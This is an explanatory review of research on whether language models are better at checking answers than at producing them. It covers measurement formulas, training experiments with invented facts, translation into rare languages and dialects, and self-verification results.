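Researchers who disagree about whether models are better at producing answers or checking them have often measured different things. With the same set of answers from the same model, checking can come out ahead of production or behind it, depending on the formula used to measure the gap.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then checks each of its own answers by saying whether it is correct:

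| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All answers | 74 | 26 | 100 |

This model answers 60% of the questions correctly (its production accuracy, *p*). When it checks answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones (*a*) and rejects 50% of the wrong ones (*r*). Suppose that people who also answer 60% of the questions correctly have a checking accuracy (*h*) of 90%.

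| Measure | Formula | This model | A checker that always says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw checking accuracy minus production | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *p* | 74 − 60 = +14 points | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Corrected checking accuracy minus production | (*a* + *r* − 1) − *p* | 40 − 60 = −20 points | 0 − 60 = −60 points |
| Naive consistency | *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) | 74% | 100% |
| Verifier gain | *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)] − *p* | 73 − 60 = +13 points | 60 − 60 = 0 |
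| Shortfall against people | *h* − [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*] | 90 − 74 = 16 points | 90 − 60 = 30 points |

### Correcting checking accuracy for guessing

The model judges 74 answers correctly, so it seems to be 14 points better at checking answers than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues define the gap as this difference when a model checks its own answers. But a checker that accepts every answer would be right 60% of the time, so the 14 points are only the improvement over that checker. The raw lead can be very misleading for weak models. If a model gets only 20 answers right, it can reject everything and score 80% as a checker, a lead of 60 points with no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

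Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the acceptance rate on right answers (*a*) and the rejection rate on wrong answers (*r*). In this example it is 70%. A checker that ignores the answers scores 50%, however many of them are right. Correcting for chance turns 70% into (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which equals *a* + *r* − 1. The production score needs almost no correction, so the checking score is now 20 points lower than the production score.

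Statisticians call this corrected score Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing between automated graders by balanced accuracy, which ranks graders in the same order as J. In one of their cases, two graders looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contained one. The first caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader has the higher raw accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

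Youden's J also shows how much a grader shrinks real differences between models. If the invented model graded two other models, one 10 points better than the other, the grades it gave them would differ by only 4 points. This assumes it accepted their right and wrong answers at the same rates as its own.

Davidson and colleagues instead subtract the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. If α is the share of a user's proposed answers that are wrong, their corrected checking score is

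(1 − α)*a* + α*r* − max(α, 1 − α)

When half the proposed answers are wrong, the invented model scores 20 points out of a possible 50. When one in ten is wrong, it scores 86 − 90 = −4, so a user who is right nine times in ten would do better to ignore the checker.

Checking can still be more accurate than production after correcting for guessing. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score half the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its corrected checking accuracy was therefore 68%, compared with 50% for production.

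### Why a perfect checker can look inconsistent

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of ChatGPT that answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 and then called "7+8=15" false. The simplest measure of such contradictions is naive consistency, the share of a model's own answers that it accepts.

The invented model accepts 74 of its 100 answers, so its naive consistency is 74%. This equals its raw checking accuracy only because it happens to accept as many wrong answers as it rejects. Naive consistency doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are right, so a checker that accepts every answer scores 100%. A perfect checker would score only 60%, because it would reject the model's 40 wrong answers.

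Li and colleagues point out the problem with a model that always says yes and propose two remedies. On some tasks, they ask the model for a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and count it as consistent if it accepts the first kind and rejects the second. On others, the model chooses between two texts shown in random order. In 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average across five tasks, with scores from 52% to 95%.

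If the invented model rejected half of its deliberately wrong answers, it would score (74 + 50) / 2 = 62% on the first kind of test. A checker that accepted every answer would score 50%. A perfect checker would score only 80%, because it would reject answers that the model meant to be right but got wrong.

### How much filtering improves the answers

Developers often care more about whether a checker improves the final answers than about its accuracy. If the invented model keeps only the answers it accepts, 54 of the remaining 74 are right. This share, called precision, is 73%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus production accuracy, which is 13 percentage points here.

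Some algebra connects this to the corrected checking score:

gain = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* + *r* − 1) / (share of answers accepted)

With the model's numbers, the gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.74 = 0.13. The gain is positive whenever the corrected checking score is above zero, as long as the model gets some answers right and some wrong. A model can therefore score much lower at checking answers than at producing them and still improve its answers by checking them.

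Filtering leaves 26 questions without an answer, so the model has to try those again. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that makes *n* attempts at each question and submits a random one of those it accepts:

success rate = precision × [1 − (1 − share accepted)^*n*]

With one attempt, the invented model gets 54% right. This is worse than not checking, because it rejects six right answers and has nothing to replace them with. It reaches 68% with two attempts and 72% with three, but can never exceed 73%.

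These figures assume that all the questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model is right 90% of the time on half of them and 30% on the other half, while *a* and *r* stay the same. Unlimited attempts would raise the easy half to 94% and the hard half to 44%. The average would be 69%, a gain of 9 points instead of 13. If the model always got the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong, more attempts would not raise its accuracy, although its precision would still be 73%.

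Real questions differ a lot in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts, but the measured solve rates imply only 61%.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, account for this by working out the improvement on each question separately. They reweight the model's answers to a question by its own verdicts:

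new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × weight

In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. This generation-verification gap is the average score after reweighting minus the average score before. In the example with easy and hard questions, it is 9 points.

They also define a relative gap, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. For each question, they divide the improvement by the largest possible improvement, then average the results. In the example, easy questions gain about 4 of a possible 10 points and hard ones about 14 of a possible 70, so the relative gap is 31%.

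Verifier gain is simpler to compute and still useful for comparing checkers. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of models, with one model answering and the other checking. Verifier gain correlated more strongly with the improvement from real retries as the limit rose from three attempts to ten. But a correlation can be strong even if the formula overstates every gain.

### Other definitions of the gap

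*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for nearly the opposite quantity. Its gap is the share of questions with at least one right answer among several attempts, minus the share on which the checker selects a right one. A large gap of this kind is a failure, whereas a large gap as Song and colleagues define it is an opportunity. On equally hard questions, the invented model would almost always produce a right answer within ten attempts and would submit one 73% of the time, so this gap would be 27 points. With a perfect checker, it would be zero, while Song and colleagues' gap would be 40 points.

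*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares a model's accuracy when selecting from several of its answers with its accuracy on a single answer. In one test, the selection is made by majority vote, which can produce a positive gap without the model judging any answer.

*RankAlign* (2025) instead measures the correlation between a model's odds of writing an answer and its odds of calling that answer correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) argues that the two need not match when a question has several right answers. A good checker should be highly confident that helium is a noble gas and equally willing to say so of argon. But when the model has to name one noble gas, it can't give both a probability near 100%.

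### Which answers the model has to check

So far the wrong answers have been the model's own mistakes. An evaluator could replace all 40 with obvious errors, like "Banana" as the capital of France, or with subtle ones. Suppose the model rejects 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, while people stay at 90% accuracy:

| Wrong answers | Raw lead | Corrected lead | Share of answers accepted | Gain in precision | Shortfall against people |
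|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | +32 | +25 | 56% | +36 | −2 |
| The model's own mistakes | +14 | −20 | 74% | +13 | 16 |
| Subtle errors | +6 | −40 | 82% | +6 | 24 |

Every figure changes, and two change sign, even though the model is the same. When the errors come from elsewhere, the share accepted no longer measures the model's consistency with itself, and the gain no longer predicts how much the model would improve its own answers.

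Models seem to be unusually bad at rejecting their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images and found that every checker was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after controlling for how lenient each checker was. Lu and colleagues also found that models accept too many of their own wrong answers.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model was strongly biased toward "yes" when checking its own answers, but it readily rejected clearly wrong answers. It changed its answer on 75% of trials with hard wrong answers from elsewhere, 93% with easy ones and 99% with unrelated ones. The tendency to say yes therefore varies with the answer being checked, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it.

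Both rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct responses but only 85% of GPT-5's. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own work, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the errors themselves rather than from a preference for familiar work.

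The result also depends on which right answers the model checks. If it checks only one answer of its own per question, it never checks a right answer to a question it got wrong, so the test can't reveal facts that it recognizes but fails to produce. An evaluator could instead give the invented model the right answers to the 40 questions it missed. Suppose it accepted 24 of them. It also accepted 20 wrong answers to the same questions, so most of those 24 acceptances could be due to a general tendency to accept answers rather than hidden knowledge.

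### How both views can be true of one model

On the raw scores, the invented model is 14 points more accurate at checking than at producing, but 16 points less accurate at checking than people who produce equally well. If 16 points is a large enough margin, the generative AI paradox also holds. Both claims can be true whenever a model's checking accuracy lies between its production accuracy and the checking accuracy of people who produce equally well.

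Correcting for guessing makes the contrast between people and the model sharper. If people accept 90% of right answers and reject 90% of wrong ones, their corrected checking accuracy is 80%, 20 points above their production, while the model's is 20 points below its own production.

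## Facts and languages seen rarely in training

A model that has seen a fact many times can usually both produce it and check it. If checking needs less training data than production, a model should also recognize many rarer facts that it can't produce. This is hard to test on real facts, because nobody can easily count how often a fact appears in a model's training text. Davidson and colleagues used invented facts instead.

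### Teaching models invented facts

The researchers invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They worded each fact in ten different sentences and trained eight open models on them. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

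The training text contained only statements. After each epoch (one pass through the text), the researchers asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They asked the second question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model could not do well by always replying "True".

All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. For a time, their accuracy was well above chance at checking but still near zero at producing, so guessing can't explain the whole difference. The larger models closed the gap sooner, and the smaller Phi-4 never closed it. The training loss did not reflect these changes, because it could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

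Davidson and colleagues suggest that checking is easier partly because the model only has to choose between two verdicts. To name the cure, it has to pick every token of "Hoibalbali" from its whole vocabulary, and one wrong token makes the answer wrong. Invented names may be especially hard to produce, since nothing else a model has learned helps it spell them. The gap might be smaller when the answer is a familiar word like "Paris".

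The researchers also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check whether the models had started to accept it as a cure for everything. Accuracy on such questions stayed close to its level before training. But malaria is a fairly easy wrong match to reject, because it is a real disease. The researchers did not pair the drug with a second invented disease, because they thought such a question would have no clear answer. A model could therefore pass these tests by recognizing that both names came from the invented material, without remembering which drug goes with which disease.

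### What later training does to a fact

In the second phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' accuracy at producing the invented facts collapsed. Their accuracy at checking those facts declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had been trained longer on the invented facts.

A model might recognize a fact but be unable to produce it either because it saw the fact too rarely in training or because later training erased its ability to produce it. A test of the finished model can't show which happened.

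In the third phase, the researchers rewrote every sentence about a fact to give a new answer and continued training. The models started producing the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the old and the new, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state.

The models' training data never stated that the old answer was now wrong. Real updates often have the same problem, since someone writing about a new prime minister has little reason to add that the previous one no longer holds the office. The persistence that helps a model recognize a fact after unrelated training also makes it accept outdated answers. After an update, a user would do better to ask one of these models for the answer than to propose an answer for it to confirm.

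These experiments used short, clear sentences and models that had already finished their main training. Models learn most real facts during that main training, from messier text, so the gap for those facts could be larger or smaller.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training of GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3, so they used real facts from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of coverage. Closing prices of the S&P 500 share index get a lot, scores of NBA basketball games get less, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery get very little. The wrong candidates were close to the truth, with prices off by up to 2%, basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers by up to 20.

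Davidson and colleagues describe three regimes, depending on a fact's coverage in the training data. With very little coverage, models can neither produce nor check the fact. With more, they can check it but not reliably produce it, and with enough, they can do both. Share prices reached the third regime for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. Song and colleagues had found no gap between checking and producing on a set of factual questions, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to models having seen those facts often enough to do both.

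Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle regime, where GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time. Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of these games, one of them is right, and they ask GPT-5.4 to check both scores. It will accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time, and neither 18% of the time. These figures come from multiplying the model's average rates, so they assume that its two verdicts are independent.

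The three kinds of fact differ in how easy they are to guess, as well as in coverage. A share index usually moves little from day to day, so a model that knows its value that week can come close, while lottery numbers are random. Comparing years within one dataset therefore gives better evidence than comparing datasets.

Davidson and colleagues also report averages over the three datasets. The last column of this table corrects their checking scores for guessing:

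| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Corrected checking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

Before correction, GPT-5.4 was 28 points more accurate at checking facts than at producing them. After correction, the gap is one point, and no other model is more than two points better at checking. The middle regime may still exist, because the averages combine it with facts that models know well and facts they don't know at all, and GPT-5.4 remains better at checking than producing facts about basketball games from around 2013. But the averages give little support to a general claim that these models check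 facts better than they produce them.

The same correction also affects the paper's finding that the gap is wider in smaller models. The uncorrected gap grows from 28 points in GPT-5.4 to 39 in GPT-5.4 nano, and from 18 in the largest Gemini model to 31 in the smallest. Guessing alone widens this gap as a model's knowledge shrinks, even if the model is no better at checking answers than at producing them. GPT-5.4 nano never produced a correct answer and often declined to try, but it never declined to check one, even though its checking was less accurate than guessing.

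Raising the reasoning effort setting from low to medium didn't help much. Production hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 mini mostly accepted more answers, right or wrong. It accepted 91% of right answers, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%.

Some verdicts may also depend on a model's assumptions about the test. In one response about a lottery draw from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers after reasoning that such prompts usually quote real records. In another, its reasoning included a suspicion that someone had made the numbers up to test it.

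The researchers looked for outdated answers in these models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart. They asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, using songs that had held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. The models rejected these songs less often than random songs from the top ten, especially when they were only one week off. Davidson and colleagues see this as a trace of the multi-verse state. But Gemini 3 Flash was about as likely to accept songs from later weeks as from earlier ones, which looks more like confusion between nearby dates. GPT-5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks, which fits their explanation.

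### Right answers that a model never gives

Ranking answers avoids some of the trouble with yes/no verdicts, because a general tendency to say yes raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike. Gekhman and colleagues, who studied the question about the Volvo B58, define a model's knowledge of a fact as

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

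The score can be the probability of writing the answer, the probability of "True" or the output of a probe. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher *K* than any score based on its output probabilities.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about a person's spouse, the company that makes a product, the author of a book or a musician's record label. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. Many of the facts were obscure, and the models answered only 21% of the questions correctly on average when using greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step.

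For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another model judged which answers were right, and the researchers checked its judgments and found them more than 99% accurate.

For every model and every type of question, the probability of "True" ranked the answers better than the probability of writing them. Since both scores ranked the same answers, this is good evidence that these models were better at checking obscure facts than at producing them.

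The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best outward score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These differences are relative, so a 40% gap could mean that the outward score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly and the probe 70%. "True" was always the best outward score, so the 40% measures how far the probe outperformed the model's own checking, not how far checking outperformed production.

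In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer, which the researchers had added, above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it in any of the samples. Counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1% lowers the share to 7.2%.

Luck may explain a few of these cases. The Volvo question had only four wrong candidates, so if one right answer were added, a random ranking would put it first a fifth of the time. But the judging model marked more than 300,000 answers to the marriage questions as wrong, so the average question of that type had far more candidates.

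The researchers also tried using the probe to improve the models' answers. When it picked the best of the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always included among the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A real system couldn't use this second method, because someone has to supply the right answer, but the result shows how much accuracy the models lost by never producing that answer. Poor recognition also lowered accuracy a lot. The samples included a right answer for 44.3% of questions, and the probe picked one for only about half of those.

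### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

The probe may have learned some of this knowledge during its own training, instead of finding it in the model. To reduce this risk, Gekhman and colleagues used a linear classifier, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights. They trained it on 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the test. For the marriage questions, they also made sure that no person asked about in training was an answer in the test, or the reverse, so the probe couldn't learn who someone's spouse was and then use that to answer the same question about the spouse.

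To train the probe, the researchers used questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had given to the same question at a high temperature. If the right answers had come from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, the probe might have learned only to tell which questions were easy for the model. The wrong answers came from the model itself because a probe can often reject wrong answers from other sources just by detecting that the model would be unlikely to write them.

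Halving the number of training questions barely changed the probe's performance. This also counts against the objection, since a probe that relied on facts from its training questions should do worse with fewer of them.

These precautions make it unlikely that the probe supplied the facts, but it still had an advantage over the model's own checking. The probe learned from 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the model judged each answer from a single instruction without examples. The researchers' definition requires the probe to beat every possible outward score, but they tested only three, and a better prompt might have brought out some of the same knowledge.

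The right and wrong training answers also differed in style. Each right answer was the model's most likely one and exactly matched the database, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce stranger text. The probe may have learned to favour answers that resemble database entries, and the reference answers in the test resemble them too.

### Translating into and out of less-written languages

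Translation tests both abilities on the same language. To translate from Romansh into German, a model has to understand Romansh, and to translate the other way, it has to write it. Romansh is a Swiss language with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers and six written varieties, which are often mutually unintelligible. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, measured both directions with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one:

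| Model | Romansh to German | German to Romansh |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 11.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 35.6 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.3 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.2 | 23.6 |

BLEU scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, so the table alone doesn't prove that the models understand Romansh twice as well as they write it. Their mistakes are better evidence of a gap. When Gemini 2.5 Flash translated into Sutsilvan, the smallest variety, its output was closer to Rumantsch Grischun, the variety most common online. It scored 10.0 against the human Sutsilvan translation and 27.2 against the Rumantsch Grischun one. Only about 58% of the words in its output were in a Sutsilvan dictionary, compared with 88.5% in text written by people.

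Differences between the varieties of Romansh affect translation out of the language much less than translation into it. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (2025) scored Gemini 2.5 Flash with ChrF, which counts the strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. The model's scores ranged from 68.5 to 77.7 for translation out of the six varieties and from 43.7 to 66.0 for translation into them.

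Newer models have improved but still have the problem. Gemini 3 Pro scored 17.3 for translation into Sutsilvan, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 14.8. The newer Flash model was slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro at translating out of Romansh but worse at translating into it, so the two abilities don't always improve together. Vamvas and colleagues also trained a much smaller translation model on Romansh text, and it scored 40.5 for Sutsilvan, so the large models' low scores can't be due to the language or the metric alone.

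Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, a project at Meta, compared many more languages. They grouped 274 languages by resource level, roughly how much usable text each has, and measured translation into and out of English with ChrF++, which also counts shared words. These are their results for two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B:

| Resource level | GPT-OSS, into English | GPT-OSS, out of English | Gemma 3, into English | Gemma 3, out of English |
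|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64.6 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| Medium | 49.9 | 43.7 | 51.3 | 40.9 |
| Low | 33.6 | 26.0 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Very low | 25.4 | 16.0 | 27.4 | 14.8 |
| Zero | 24.3 | 13.4 | 24.6 | 11.6 |

For languages with plenty of text, the two directions score almost the same. The difference grows as text becomes scarcer, reaching 11 points for GPT-OSS and 13 for Gemma 3. This is what one would expect if understanding a language takes less data than writing it.

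The scores in the bottom rows may overstate how much a model understands. A model that has misunderstood a sentence can still write fluent English, which will share common words such as "the" with the correct translation. A score of 24 may therefore reflect very little understanding.

Alastruey and colleagues also tried to count the languages that models can handle, using Bible passages in 1,560 languages. They estimate that NLLB-200, an earlier translation model from Meta, conveys the core meaning of most sentences when it translates into English from 221 languages. When translating from English, existing models produced almost random output for all but about 300 to 400 languages. The second number is higher only because it reflects a weaker standard, since output can be better than random and still useless to a reader. The researchers acknowledge that better instructions might have helped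 some models identify the rarer languages.

Vamvas and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the difference. A model may be able to use related languages to understand Romansh, just as an Italian speaker can follow some of it, but this helps less with writing. The language may also have several competing written forms, and a model can read any of them but has to pick one when it writes. Tokenizers also tend to split words in rare languages into more pieces, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The researchers think the competing forms matter most for Romansh, but they didn't test the explanations against one another.

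### Dialects that models understand but rarely write

Unlike a rare language, a dialect of a major language may appear often in a model's training data. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of three customers who complain about a late parcel in Indian, Northern British and Australian English. According to the paper, a current model will understand all three but reply to each in standard American English. Tests usually miss this because they give the model dialect to read but don't look at what it writes.

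Speech models show a similar gap between understanding Chinese dialects and speaking them. *BoSS* (2025) found that some models understood dialect questions well but all did poorly at replying in dialect. In *TELEVAL* (2025), every model also scored substantially lower on replying in dialect than on understanding it. That test required models to adopt the speaker's dialect without being told to, and they often replied in Mandarin. A low score on such a test may only reflect a default to the standard language, rather than an inability to speak the dialect.

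In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on the dialects of eight Arabic-speaking countries, and tried to distinguish an inability to write a dialect from a tendency not to. Most people in those countries speak a dialect at home and learn Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, at school. The models translated from the dialects into English better than from English into the dialects. When users wrote in a dialect, the models usually replied in the standard language. Even when the researchers asked in English for a reply in a particular dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 13% for using it, and only for half of the dialects.

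When models did write in dialect, however, they were about as fluent as in standard Arabic. Examples in the prompt made them use dialect more. The base versions of two models kept to the user's dialect better than the chat versions, which suggests that later training taught the chat versions to prefer standard Arabic. These models could write the dialects but rarely did, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash seems not to have known enough Sutsilvan words.

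Robinson and colleagues call their result an apparent reversal of the generative AI paradox, but they did not compare the models with people.

Models also understand dialects less well than standard languages. Painter and colleagues report that, before any dialect training, three models scored 10 to 12 points lower on a set of English comprehension tests when the tests were rewritten in African American English. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) found a similar drop on exam-style questions. One model built for Arabic answered 67.4% of them correctly in English, 57.7% in Modern Standard Arabic and 52.7% on average in five dialects.

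## Whether better problem solvers are better checkers

Solving problems and checking answers require much of the same knowledge, so a model that gets better at solving should also get better at checking. Whether it gets better at checking its own work is harder to predict, because as a model improves it makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are probably the hardest for it to detect. Most of the evidence is consistent with this. Better solvers tend to judge answers more accurately, but the strongest models often gain little from checking their own answers.

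### Self-checking in the models of 2024

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, which newer models have long since surpassed. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each answer once. The researchers then kept the answers that the model rated highest and measured the resulting rise in accuracy, which they call the generation-verification gap.

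On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method of checking, even though they could solve some of the problems. Larger models did better when they reasoned in writing and scored each answer from 1 to 10. With this method, the relative gap, which is the share of the possible improvement that checking achieves, grew steadily with the computation used in training. The absolute gap showed no such trend, probably because a model that already solves most problems has little left to gain.

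The results also depended on how the models checked. When the researchers ranked answers by the probability of the word "Correct", some mid-sized models, such as Llama 3 8B, gained nothing. The much smaller Qwen2 0.5B gained 3.4 points this way, but less than one point when it reasoned in writing. Requiring an answer to pass several kinds of check usually worked better than any single check, which suggests that the methods catch different mistakes.

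Models also checked one another's answers, which separated the effects of solving and checking. Larger checkers produced larger gains when the solver was fixed, but larger solvers produced smaller gains when the checker was fixed, because their mistakes were harder to detect. These two effects offset each other when a model checks itself, so a better model can gain either more or less.

On 3,610 trivia questions, checking hardly helped. Qwen2 72B answered 41% correctly, and checking changed its accuracy by less than one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues instead attribute the result to the choice of well-covered facts. The measure also misses any fact that a model recognizes but never produces, because it counts only right answers that appear among the samples. For the obscure facts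 that Gekhman and colleagues tested, the samples often contained no right answer.

On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking. It raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not improve the 7B model's. The 7B model was right in 2.1% of its attempts, an average of two to three in every 128, so there were correct answers for a perfect checker to find.

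A model may be unable to check a solution even when the check is easy in principle. Song and colleagues guess that most models' training data contained examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking a Sudoku. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it.

A model can also train on the answers it approves and then repeat the process. When Qwen1.5 models did this on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size from 7B to 72B. Some of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to find the right answer within a few attempts but less likely to find it within many. They may have failed to recognize rare right answers and so learned not to give them.

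### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

A year later, Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Most of the comparisons used 21 chat and reasoning models, which checked their own answers and those of other models, both in the same family and in other families.

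Models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately, whether the answers came from themselves, other models in their family, or other families. But they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Keeping only the accepted answers improved accuracy least when models checked themselves, and better solvers did not gain more from self-checking. The strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking themselves but were much more useful for checking other families.

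This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that larger models gain more, but the two groups tested different kinds of model. Song and colleagues used base models, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models had learned to reason at length before answering. The older families in the newer study, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, did gain something from self-checking. The two groups also used different measures, and the earlier trend held only for the relative gap.

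Lu and colleagues propose that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check to find. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The difference is large, but a keyword search can't show whether the model checked anything or corrected a mistake, because a model may write "wait" without doing either. The families also differ in many other ways. A better test would stop a reasoning model from checking while it solves a problem, then measure whether a separate check becomes more useful.

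Another explanation is similarity between models. The researchers measured how similar different models' solutions were and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, checking also helped less when the two models were more similar. A checker may share the assumption that led to a wrong answer, and this is most likely when it checks its own answers.

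Arithmetic may also account for some of the difference. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises a solver's accuracy from 50% to 82%, a gain of 32 points, but from 90% to only 98%, a gain of 8. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver, whereas the averages for other families include many weak solvers. This can't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers, though those answers may be more convincing.

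Checking helped most with school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. It helped less with factual questions and specialist science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### Whether the checker has to be stronger or just different

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of checker, giving both the same answers and instructions. Three small models, with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters, each attempted a problem four times. If a model's answers differed, a checker examined them and could overrule the majority. The checker was either the model that had written the answers or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI.

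| Problems | Majority of four answers | The model checks itself | gpt-oss-120b checks | A perfect choice among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| Engineering entrance exam (JEEBench) | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% | 41.8% |

The small models would have scored higher by taking the majority answer than by checking their own solutions, although the difference on the entrance exam could be due to chance. In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each lawn she mowed after the first four. A model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that also counted the first four.

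A checker has to be very reliable to overrule a majority, because the vote is itself good evidence of which answer is right. In a trial run on school mathematics, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78% of the time, while an answer with one vote was right 10% of the time. To justify choosing the answer with one vote over the answer with three, the checker's approval would have to be about 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. When the small models checked themselves, it was only 1.6 times as likely. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 47.5 times as likely on school mathematics.

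gpt-oss-120b performed worse because its instructions required it to list every condition a solution relied on and mark each one as met or violated. Under these instructions, it approved only a quarter of the right answers on the entrance exam. When it could reason freely before choosing, its accuracy on that exam rose from 27.5% to 36.7%.

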